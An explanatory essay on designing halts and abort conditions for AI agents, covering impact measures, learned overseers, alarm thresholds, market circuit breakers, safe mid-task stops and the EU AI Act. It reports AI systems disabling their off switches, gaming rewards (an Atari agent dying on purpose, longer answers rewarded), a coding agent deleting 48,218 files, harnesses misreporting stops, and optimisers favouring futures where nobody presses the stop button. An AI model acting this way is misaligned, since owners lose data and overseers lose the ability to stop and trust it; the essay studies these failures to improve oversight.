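In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, relative reachability with the third baseline avoided the bad behaviour in the sushi and vase tasks. With it, the machine also learned to push a box aside, where it could be recovered, rather than into a corner. These were tiny grid worlds, and the exact method needs the reachability of every state from every other, which is impractical for anything much larger. In another grid world, with the second baseline, versions that penalised only losses led the machine to disable its off switch, which should worry anybody who relies on a halt.

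Arbital describes deeper problems with measuring impact. In a chaotic system such as the weather, any action eventually changes almost everything, so a naive measure gives every action the maximum penalty and no longer discourages any of them. A machine might behave well only until it understands the world well enough to predict these distant effects. Two machines can also hide each other's impact. If each would take over the whole job when the other stopped, each can calculate that its own inaction would have changed nothing. A company that runs several interchangeable agents should therefore measure their combined effect.

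The measure may be more useful for deciding what to ask the operators. Arbital suggests that a machine could rank a plan's effects by size and show the operators all the large ones, so that nobody has to define in advance which large effects are acceptable. For an ordinary business agent, a crude count of the records, recipients or dollars affected might be enough to rank them.

### Judgement by a person or a model

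If people can recognise a bad outcome but can't write a rule for it, they could watch the machine and stop it themselves. The pump's Emergency Regret Button works this way, since pressing it makes a reset almost certain. But the pump then favours futures in which nobody presses the button, including those in which the user can't.

A person also can't watch everything. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train a program to take over from a human overseer. For about four and a half hours, the overseer watched an AI learning to play a slowed-down Atari game and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as entering a forbidden zone, without ever having to define a catastrophe in words. The researchers then trained a second program, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions. After that, the Blocker took over and the game ran at full speed.

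In two simple games, Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe, and the AI still learned to play well. In Pong, the Blocker even worked on an AI that had been trained to seek out the forbidden zone. But it had to remain active. When Saunders and colleagues punished an AI for catastrophes without blocking them, the AI never stopped causing them, because it kept forgetting how bad they were.

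Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was to lose a life on the first level, but an AI could score more by dying at a precise moment and replaying part of that level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the AI learned to wait in the top right-hand corner of the screen and let the Coyote kill it. The overseer's examples had apparently included nothing like this, and the Blocker did not stop it. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in those examples and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the death rate twentyfold. The AI still lost lives on the first level, but at one fiftieth of the rate with no oversight.

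Their formula for the overseer's time shows why the method is hard to extend:

time = seconds per judgement × situations seen per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong this came to 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. The second number was small because an untrained AI blundered constantly. An AI that already avoided most catastrophes would attempt one in about 100,000 situations, so the overseer would need 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. A machine therefore takes longer to learn from a person what its rare disasters look like if it already behaves well. Saunders and colleagues suggest having an AI seek out catastrophes, which is sensible in a simulation.

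They also chose catastrophes that an overseer could prevent at the last moment. No single bottle was fatal in Wiener's factory, so an overseer could not have prevented the catastrophe by blocking one. An overseer who judges one action at a time will miss harm that builds up slowly, and may stop an action like move 37, whose value appears only much later.

A language model can judge much faster than a person and doesn't need 120 examples of each disaster. But a judge that learned from examples is itself a proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a scoring model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model may then always score longer answers higher, and an AI that optimises against those scores will keep adding words after they stop helping. In that study, quality rose and then fell as optimisation continued, which the paper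 attributes mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger scoring models were more robust.

The 2026 results on model judges described earlier are mixed. GPT-5.4 completed far fewer tasks under Zhuang and colleagues' monitor, Yu and colleagues' reviewer was part of a method that helped modestly, and a human often disagreed with Waghmare and Sufi's AI-drafted labels. None of these judges was looking for anything as obvious as an exploding building. The results suggest that general intelligence is not enough to qualify a model as a judge, and that it needs to be tested on the job it will do.

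### Is it enough to catch gross failures?

The commenter quoted in the first section thought that a genie's worst mistakes would also be the easiest to recognise. If so, the abort condition doesn't need to encode a whole morality. Saunders and colleagues relied on a similar distinction when they pointed out that a car learning to drive may go too slowly but must never hit a pedestrian, and that a person can teach the second rule without settling how fast to drive. The theorem about unhackable proxies doesn't refute this hope, because it concerns the ranking of every pair of policies, while a halt needs only a minimum standard.

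But several of the failures in this section were not gross up close. In the traffic simulation, the motorway flowed faster than ever while a few cars stood still on a slip road. The glucose model reduced its patient's health risk. It counted as harmful only because it used more insulin than a poor patient might want to pay for, and a rich patient might have been happy with it. To catch such cases, an owner has to measure what each user cares about, which requires a more complicated rule.

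Even with the gross failures removed, the machine can still select the highest-scoring outcome that remains, which may lie just inside the limit. If the pump resets whenever the mother's heart stops, it will still select a future in which she lands far away, barely alive. This is a great improvement on the explosion, and a cap on distance would improve it further, but it is not what the user meant by a rescue.

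A second reply is that AI no longer needs anybody to write out human values. Current models can recognize that blowing up the building is not an acceptable way to get someone's mother out, and some people have taken that as evidence against Yudkowsky's essay. But as Yudkowsky insisted in a May 2024 note, the essay is about what a machine would have to want, not what it could understand. It doesn't predict that chatbots would misunderstand ordinary wishes, so their success doesn't refute it. The essay also doesn't show that a machine that understands a wish will ignore it, only that a short measure leaves out most of what the user cares about.

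The critics do have a point about building an automatic halt, though. The pump's user had a few seconds to supply all the missing information by hand, as a list of exceptions. A model that understands the wish already has much of that information. If it watches the scene and controls the reset, it can reject the explosion, the fall and the crumbling walls without a separate entry for each. Understanding is therefore more useful in the model that judges the outcome than in the machine that produces it, because the judge can stop the machine even if the machine's goals differ from the user's.

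This still depends on the judge having full information about the outcome, not just a distance reading, early enough for a halt to help. The judge must also be right about situations unlike any in its training, including those a strong optimiser finds because the judge is wrong about them. The owner must also choose the level of suspicion at which the judge stops the machine.

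## Setting the alarm: false alarms, misses and delay

The judge, whether a person or a program, will rarely be certain that an outcome is pathological, so the right level of suspicion depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The threshold rule

Let q be the probability, given a warning, that the machine is about to do something pathological. Here C is the cost of a needless halt, such as an hour of lost work, and L is the loss that a halt would avert. An owner who halts the machine expects to waste (1 − q)·C, and one who lets it run expects to lose q·L. Halting is cheaper when q·L is greater than (1 − q)·C, which rearranges to

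q > C/(C + L)

If a needless halt costs $1,000 and a needed one averts a $1 million loss, the owner should stop the machine once q exceeds about 0.1%. Waiting until the warning is more likely right than wrong makes sense only if a needless halt costs as much as the disaster.

L excludes any damage the owner could repair afterwards. If a backup would recover 90% of the $1 million, the halt averts only $100,000 and the threshold rises to about 1%. An owner with good backups can therefore use a less sensitive alarm. L also excludes damage that has already happened, so a halt is worth less late in an accident.

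Under the rule, a justified halt costs nothing. If every halt costs C, the condition becomes q > C/L, which is nearly the same as the original when L is much larger than C. Uncertainty about L matters more. An owner who thinks L is equally likely to be $100,000 or $10 million should use the average, $5.05 million, which gives a threshold of 0.02%. The worst plausible loss largely determines the threshold, even if that loss is fairly unlikely.

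### Why most alarms are false

People tend to overestimate q because they forget how rare pathological actions are. Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is pathological, and that a detector catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million actions, the results would be:

| | Pathological | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |

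Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged actions, or about 1%, are pathological. The detector is still informative, because a flag raises the probability that an action is pathological from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, and no flag lowers it to about 1 in a million. Under the threshold rule, halting at every flag is worthwhile if L is more than 101 times C. If a halt costs $1,000 and the loss is $1 million, the owner should accept about a hundred needless halts for each useful one.

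People may be reluctant to accept this. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would stop needlessly ten times a day and do something pathological about once every ten days. Someone who has dismissed a hundred false alarms may well dismiss the next alarm without reading it, and then the detector's 99% catch rate would be of little use.

Raising the catch rate hardly helps, because even a detector that caught every bad action would catch only one more per million actions. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless actions instead of 1%, about 9% of its alarms would be real. An owner can often reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive. If reaching 0.1% this way lowered the catch rate to 90%, the owner would avoid about 9,000 needless halts per million actions but miss nine more bad actions. At $1,000 a halt, that would save about $9 million. The extra misses would cost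 $900,000 at $100,000 each, but at $1 million each they would cancel the savings.

### Making false alarms cheaper

One remedy is a second check on every flagged action. Another is to pause the machine briefly while that check runs, and stop it fully only if the check confirms the problem. The table shows their combined effect over a million actions, assuming a full halt costs $1,000, a pause costs $10 and each bad action stopped saves $100,000.

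| Rule | Needless halts | Bad actions stopped | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at every flag | 9,999 | 99 | −$0.1 million |
| Pause, then halt if an independent second check agrees | 100 | 98 | $9.6 million |
| The same, but the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 5,000 | 98 | $4.7 million |

Without the second check, the alarm is slightly worse than no alarm. With it, about half of the full halts are justified if the two checks make different mistakes. Two language models reading the same log may make the same mistakes, so it is better if the second check uses other evidence, such as a count of the rows left in the database. The system also should not block an action whenever the second check returns an unreadable answer, as happened in the AgentRewind tests.

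A third remedy is to apply the strict rule only to irreversible actions, where L is largest. If these make up 0.8% of an agent's actions, as in Anthropic's sample, the detector would cause about 80 needless halts in a million actions instead of nearly 10,000. The owner would rely on backups for all other actions. But many small actions that each look harmless or easy to reverse can add up to a disaster before anyone reacts.

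### Delay

For a machine that does damage at a steady rate,

damage = speed × time to stop

The time needed to stop a machine includes the time to notice the problem, decide to act and wait for the halt to take effect. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the account comes from a Reddit post the developer later deleted, so the details are uncertain.

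The agent was repairing software that analysed old stock-options data, and most of the work went well. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the trouble began when it rebuilt a testing environment that contained junctions, which are Windows pointers to folders stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted live files. It also damaged the project's git repository so badly that the file history was unrecoverable. Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup.

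The agent deleted about 468 files a second. A person who noticed after 20 seconds and took another ten to stop it would have lost about 14,000 files. An automatic halt set to trigger at 100 deletions would have triggered in about a fifth of a second. Even if it had taken another second to stop the agent, the developer would have lost fewer than 600 files.

Asking a person to approve each command might not have helped either. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* reports that the deletions came from a clean-up script the agent had written, so the developer could have approved all of them with one click. A limit on deletions therefore has to count files rather than commands. Such a limit can't stop a single command that deletes everything at once, like the one that removed PocketOS's database, so a command like that has to be checked before it runs.

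### Knight Capital

Financial markets have used preset halts for decades, and regulators have published detailed accounts of their successes and failures. One of the clearest failures was at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. On 1 August 2012, a software fault that ran for about 45 minutes cost the firm more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains how the loss happened.

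Knight was installing new code on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. A technician missed one server, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that signaled to this function that an order was complete, and never retested the function. A marker on the new orders switched the old function on, and the server sent out small orders continuously, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

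Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the router and the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. But their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, didn't display the account's limit, and lagged when trading was heavy.

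That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. If they had grown steadily, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Such a low limit might have caused false alarms on other days, since the account held positions from several sources. A $200 million limit would have tripped after about 80 seconds. If the losses had also grown steadily, Knight would have lost about $14 million by then.

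The SEC also noted that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control could flag 212 incoming orders turning into millions of outgoing ones without needing a definition of a bad trade. Knight knew how to build automatic stops, because it already used them for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

While the engineers looked for the fault, the router stayed connected to the market and Knight lost an average of $10 million a minute. If a needless minute offline would have cost $100,000, the threshold rule would have justified disconnecting the router once the engineers saw a 1% chance that it was faulty. Instead, they tried to roll back the update by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too.

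Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices. It fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the new code could have prevented the 2012 disaster. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

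### 24 August 2015

Knight had too few automatic halts, but a market can also have too many. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, and the next year US exchanges adopted *circuit breakers*, which halt trading across the whole market after a large fall (IEX, *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)*, 2020). Robert Glauber, who advised the commission that proposed the breakers, recalled a worry much like Wiener's, that markets were moving "faster than people could calculate" (China Daily, *Liu Shiyu replaces Xiao Gang as head of China's securities watchdog*, 2016).

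After a sudden crash in May 2010, the exchanges added a graded system for individual securities. According to the LULD Plan Participants, it blocks trades outside a set price band and pauses trading to accommodate more fundamental price moves.

On the morning of 24 August 2015, US share prices fell sharply and this system halted trading 1,278 times. According to the regulator's figures in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of these halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds whose shares trade like a company's. About 80% of such products had no halts.

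The halts were concentrated in funds that few people trade. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds, of which 90 had at least one halt, 50 had more than four and one had 11. Only one of the 48 most heavily traded funds had a halt, compared with 23% of the least traded group. When a fund has few buyers, its price can drop without a matching fall in the value of the shares it holds, so the same limits may produce more false alarms in thinly traded funds.

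Not all the alarms were false. Three of the funds tracked the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Two stayed close to the price of futures on the index, but the third moved far from it and was halted twice. Between the halts, the gap between its buying and selling prices was more than 250 times the average, so the first halt had caught a real problem but had not fixed it. *Traders, Start Your Engines*, from the fund industry's trade body, ICI, suggests that the exchanges' lack of common rules for reopening may have contributed to the day's trouble.

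The market-wide breaker did not trip, because it required a 7% fall in the S&P 500 and the published index fell only 5.2%. The largest fund tracking the index fell 7.8%. The SEC staff's summary, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, attributes the difference to the many companies that had not yet opened for trading on the New York Stock Exchange, for which the index still used closing prices from the previous Friday.

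It's hard to say whether this miss did any harm, because a 15-minute halt could have stopped trading near the fund's lowest price. The fund reached that low by 9:35 and had recovered past its opening price by 9:40. Still, an alarm is unreliable if it works only because its data are out of date.

The following April, the SEC (2016) approved a change to the rule for individual securities, hoping to prevent unnecessary pauses. If a security doesn't trade in the opening auction, the system now measures its price moves from the previous day's close. The previous close is a reasonable starting point for measuring a fall, but the mistake on 24 August was to use it as the current price. An alarm on an AI agent needs a similar rule for old or missing readings.

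### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, rose or fell by 5%, trading would stop for 15 minutes. A 7% move would stop it for the rest of the day, according to BOFIT (2016), a Bank of Finland research institute.

The breaker tripped on its first day of trading, 4 January. The index was down about 4% for most of the morning, and the loss reached 5% soon after lunch. Once trading resumed, the loss grew to 7% in six minutes, according to a bank analyst quoted by cnyes (2016). The next day the Chinese regulator defended the breaker as a "cooling-off period" in a statement printed in Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016).

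On 7 January the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in about two minutes, and HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016) records that Shanghai trading was suspended for the day from 9:58. The regulator withdrew the breaker that evening. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman as saying that the "negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect".

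Even these automatic halts took time. According to Shanghai exchange figures reported by Tang (2016), the index had fallen 5.38% at the first halt that day and 7.21% at the second. Computers had to calculate the index from prices in two markets, send it out and process the suspension, and some trades still went through in the meantime. An owner who can't accept a loss of more than 7% therefore needs a trigger somewhat below 7%.

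But a lower trigger trips more often. China's breaker closed the market early on two of the four days it was in force, while the American one tripped only once between 1988 and 2019. The American levels are now 7%, 13% and 20%, so a market that reopens after the first halt can fall another six percentage points before the next. In China it could fall only two, and analysts told Fortune that the triggers were too low and too close together.

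The American breaker then tripped four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. The group considered lowering the first trigger to 5% but rejected the change because triggers set too low had caused the industry trouble before. Its members came from the exchanges and their self-regulator, with advisers from trading firms, so they were judging their own system. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also reaches a favourable conclusion, but finds that prices became more volatile immediately after the market reopened.

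### Does a known threshold attract prices?

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell while they still can, and push the price down to the threshold. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market with and without a circuit breaker. With one, prices became much more volatile as they approached the threshold, which made a halt more likely, and the researchers found support for this in market data. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of their trading is to share risk and how much is irrational speculation.

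Other evidence is mixed. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied stocks that had their own daily price limits. On one measure, the pull of those limits was six times stronger when the whole market was close to a halt, but the study covered only a small group of stocks. By contrast, the World Federation of Exchanges, which represents the exchanges that run the breakers, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts of March 2020. This is weak evidence, because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second.

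Researchers also disagree about whether China's breaker had a magnet effect. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. But prices were already falling for other reasons, and nobody can observe how far they would have fallen without the breaker.

Changing the trigger might weaken the magnet effect. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, the effect is weaker if the halt depends on how violently prices are moving instead of how far they have fallen. A similar effect could occur with a shared AI agent that stops for the day when it reaches a spending limit. As spending approaches the limit, employees may hurry to submit their jobs before the halt, and so bring it on. Giving each employee a separate allowance would remove most of the reason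 to hurry.

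## Stopping safely in the middle of a task

The threshold rule treats a needless halt as lost time, but a halt can also do damage, because a machine in the middle of a task may be the only thing keeping a dangerous situation under control. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law deals with interruption, gives the example of a chemical plant, where the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check. Simply cutting the power may cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order.

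### Suspending, shutting down and aborting

*Suspending* a machine halts it and keeps everything it needs to resume. *Shutting it down* ends its operation but leaves what it has already done unchanged. *Aborting* also clears away the unfinished task.

Suspending suits an alarm that is probably false, since the machine can pick up where it stopped. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause as holding the agent at its current step until a condition is met. The pause can also have a time limit, after which the agent resumes. Resuming automatically is risky in a safeguard, because the agent could go ahead with a suspicious action if nobody answered in time. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, instead recommends shutting the system down if the people responsible don't respond to an alert within a safe time.

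*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, includes scenarios in which someone interrupts the agent's work. To pass, the agent must stop changing things, hold or cancel queued operations, save a checkpoint, report that it has paused, and wait for explicit permission to resume. An agent fails if it acknowledges the interruption but keeps working.

Suspending or shutting down the machine is not enough if it has started processes that can continue without it. In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines an AI that is told to paint a car pink and starts by building tiny self-copying machines. A shutdown button stops the AI, but the tiny machines may carry on. If their number doubles every hour, one becomes 1,024 after ten hours. If the user switches off the AI then, there could be more than a million ten hours later.

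An *abortable* plan has its own clean-up ready at every stage. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI builds the tiny machines so that a single instruction, given at any time, makes all of them quietly destroy themselves, including the copies. Suppose the plan has steps a₁ to aₙ, and cₖ is the clean-up prepared for a stop after step k. The plan is abortable if

impact(a₁, …, aₖ, cₖ) ≤ ε for every k from 1 to n

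where ε is a small effect that the user can accept. The condition covers every step because nobody knows in advance when the abort will come. The AI must also prepare each clean-up before it takes the step, since it may be too late to design a self-destruct mechanism once the tiny machines have spread. Yudkowsky wants the abort to need as little further action from the AI as possible, which fits Vanlightly's advice that recovery should not depend on the agent.

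But any tiny machine that doesn't receive a self-destruct signal will survive and go on copying itself. It would be safer if each machine stopped unless it kept receiving permission to continue. Many chemical plants use a similar design, according to Perez, so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards a safe state. An owner can do the same with software by giving each of an agent's helpers a permission that expires after a minute unless the main program renews it.

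Abortable plans also depend on how impact is defined, and Arbital describes how a machine might satisfy a bad definition. An AI that cured cancer while trying to have little impact might kill enough people to keep the annual death rate unchanged. Similarly, an agent that tried to remove every trace of an unfinished task might delete its own logs. For ordinary business tasks, the owner can avoid the problem by listing exactly what the clean-up should remove.

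### The three stop categories

Engineers who build industrial machines face a similar choice. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. According to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*, the choice of category depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do.

A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the parts that drive the machine. This works for a slow conveyor belt that stops almost at once without power, but not for a heavy centrifuge, which would keep spinning with nothing to brake it. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while it coasts to a stop.

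A category 1 stop uses the machine's own power to bring it to rest and then cuts the power, so it suits the centrifuge. With the IRC5, a controller for industrial robots, the motors brake the robot for about a second before the power goes off, according to the controller's *Product manual*.

With a category 2 stop, the machine comes to rest in a controlled way but the power stays on. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* adds that the company's robots keep to their planned path as they stop. This is useful when an operator wants to switch a robot between operating modes. *Stop Category*, by the industrial sensor maker wenglor, says that a category 2 stop must not be used in an emergency.

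The categories translate fairly well to agents. A category 0 stop kills the agent's process and revokes its credentials at once. If an agent is sending customer records to strangers at 500 a second, an orderly stop that takes 20 seconds will leak another 10,000 records, so the owner should accept whatever mess a sudden stop leaves. A category 1 stop lets the agent finish or reverse its current step, then revokes its credentials, which is better when a half-finished step would do more harm than a short delay. A category 2 stop suspends the agent but leaves its credentials intact, for example while it waits for an answer to a routine question. By wenglor's rule, an owner who suspects real harm should not let a suspended agent keep its credentials.

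The right way to stop the same machine can also vary. An escalator's emergency button stops it immediately, which may throw riders down the steps. Perez describes a gentler "glide stop", used in Washington for ordinary halts, that slows the escalator over about 1.5 metres. If the steps have caught somebody's clothing, the sudden stop is worth the risk of a fall.

### Moving customer records between databases

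Suppose an agent has to move a shop's 100,000 customer records from an old database to a new one while the shop stays open. It could do the job in five steps.

| Step | What a sudden stop leaves | What the prepared abort does | What else must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up the old database and create tables in the new one | Empty tables, and perhaps an incomplete backup that looks usable | Deletes the tables and the incomplete backup | The backup program, which runs on the database's own server |
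| 2. Have four helper agents copy the records | Some records in both databases, with the old one still complete | Deletes only the copies listed in the migration's log | The helpers, and any program that restarts them |
| 3. Schedule a job that sends new changes across every five minutes | A job that keeps writing to an unfinished copy | Removes the job, then deletes the copies | The scheduler, and any run of the job already under way |
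| 4. Switch the website's servers to the new database | Some servers saving orders in the old database and others in the new one | Pauses sales, copies new orders back and returns every server to the old database | The tool that updates the servers, and any orders waiting in a queue |
| 5. Delete the old records | A live new database, and an old one with customers missing | Restores the deleted records, then reverses step 4 | Any delete command still running in the old database |

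Because the agent copies every record before deleting any, a sudden stop leaves duplicates but loses no records. If the agent instead moved records one at a time, deleting each before writing it to the new database, a stop between the two steps could lose a customer's record. A database normally undoes a change that a crash interrupts, but that protection does not extend to a second database.

The abort should also follow an order, first preventing new work from starting, then stopping the work already running, and only then cleaning up. If it deletes the copies while the scheduled job is still active, the job may start filling the new database again within five minutes. The helpers are a bigger problem. If four helpers each copy 1,000 records a minute for ten minutes after the main agent stops, they will add 40,000 records.

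The owner has to know that the helpers exist to be able to stop them, so *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for reliable tracking of every process that an agent starts or delegates to another agent. The agent should also log each batch of records before copying it. If it logged the batch afterwards, a sudden stop between the two steps would leave copies that the clean-up could not find.

Even a helper that the owner can find may not stop when told to. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in common agent software. Under the Model Context Protocol, a program that receives a request to cancel "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A2A, a protocol that lets agents give each other tasks, does not guarantee that a cancellation will succeed and has no command to cancel every task at once. CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, has no stop command, only limits on time and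 the number of steps.

A program may also report that a task has stopped when it is still running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test of a harness, the software that runs an agent's tools, in which someone interrupted a 30-second command. In all three trials, the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work. In the migration, a clean-up that relied on such a report could delete the copies while a helper was still writing more.

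Revoking the helpers' database credentials is more dependable than asking the helpers to stop. As Perez points out, a model's output has no effect until some other program carries it out, so closing the account or cutting the connection works whatever the model produces. The clean-up then needs its own credentials, and ordinary software should run it from stored instructions, in case the agent has crashed. It should also be safe to run twice, in case something interrupts it. Deleting the listed copies a second time does no harm, but copying orders back needs the same protection against duplicates as a repeated payment.

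Step 4 changes which database is safe to fall back on. Before the switch, the old database is complete and the shop can keep using it. A week later, the new one may hold 2,000 orders that the old one lacks, and going back could do more damage than finishing the job. If the agent has emailed customers about the change, part of the clean-up will have to be a compensating action. The owner can keep the option of going back for longer by making step 5 a separate task, done a month later with its own approval.

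If the stop was a false alarm, the owner will want to resume the migration, and the agent will need an accurate account of what happened. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends one message for a command that never ran and another for a command that did not finish. It also warns of a harness that closes a pending approval request during a stop and sends the model the message "denied, do not retry". In the migration, the agent might then skip the switch to the new database as if the owner had refused permission.

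### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers both safeguards, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Both requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

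Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The European Commission's *Article 15* says providers may achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75* reproduces the Act's explanation of fail-safe plans as mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it meets certain anomalies or goes outside set boundaries, which makes them automatic halts with abort conditions. The word "may" makes both kinds of plan optional, so a provider could try to reach the required resilience another way.

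A backup plan in this sense might not restore anything, either. In one of AESIA's examples, the provider uses several data centres to run a system for assessing police complaints, so that it stays available if one fails. The extra data centres would not help someone whose complaint the system had wrongly marked as false. AESIA also recommends copying data automatically and having tools to recover it, but its guidance is not binding.

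A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product (Annex I of the Act) or because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, critical infrastructure or access to education. An agent that moves a shop's customer records would normally be in neither group.

As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the regulation has been in force since 27 July. The new dates, given in the amended text of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports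 that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, on quality management.

The Act does not define a "safe state", and neither does AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which interprets the requirement as a mechanism or procedure for deactivating the system. But one of the guideline's own examples is an insulin pump, which may be unsafe to deactivate. A pump that delivers the wrong dose is dangerous, but some patients would also be in danger within hours if it delivered nothing. The safe state might be a fixed dose set by a doctor.

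It is also unclear whether a safe state includes the effects a system has already had. Article 14 refers to the system coming to a halt, so a provider could argue that a stopped agent is in a safe state even if its scheduled jobs are still running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has no legal force, holds whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for both halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects.

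Perez also finds that the Act doesn't specify who may order a stop, what evidence they need or when the system may start again. Of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when to resume. Perez then had two language models classify reports of harm from AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop could have applied but none occurred, agents and physical machines mostly lacked the technical means to stop. Article 14 would at least require high-risk systems to have those means.

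Until the law is clearer, owners will have to decide who can stop an agent. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's. California's rules for oil refineries suggest a better arrangement, in which any employee may recommend a shutdown but the qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order it. A company could let any employee suspend an agent, which is easy to reverse, and allow only a few people, whose identity the system verifies, to trigger an abort that deletes data.

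## When the optimiser works against the safeguards

A company can decide who may stop its agent and verify their identities, but this achieves nothing if the agent's search leads to outcomes in which none of them presses the button. This can happen without any plan to resist the button, as it does with the Outcome Pump, which makes no plans at all.

### The Regret Button

Pressing the Emergency Regret Button almost always causes a reset, so the user in Yudkowsky's story can't remember ever having pressed it. The pump discards the futures in which the user sees the explosion and presses the button, but it can keep the one in which the flaming beam kills the user first.

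The danger from the beam depends on how strongly the pump favours distance. Suppose, as before, that the mother has an ordinary chance of 1 in 1,000 of a safe rescue and 1 in 10,000 of leaving in an explosion. In 99 out of 100 explosions, the user survives and presses the button, which for simplicity always causes a reset. In the remaining one, the beam kills the user, so the chance of an explosion in which the user dies is 1 in 1,000,000.

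If the pump requires only that the mother end up outside, a safe rescue beats that explosion by 1,000 to 1. Now suppose the user rewards distance so steeply that an explosion is 100,000 times likelier than a rescue to avoid a reset. The odds become

(1/1,000) × 1 : (1/1,000,000) × 100,000 = 1 : 100

and the explosion wins by 100 to 1. The two are equally likely when the weighting is 1,000-fold. The table compares the pump with and without the button, ignoring every other way out of the building.

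| Pump | Safe rescue | Explosion, user alive | Explosion, user dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting, no button | 90.9% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| No weighting, with button | 99.9% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 100,000-fold weighting, no button | 0.01% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 100,000-fold weighting, with button | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |

With the strong pump, the button makes a rescue about a hundred times more likely, but it also raises the user's chance of dying from 1% to 99%.

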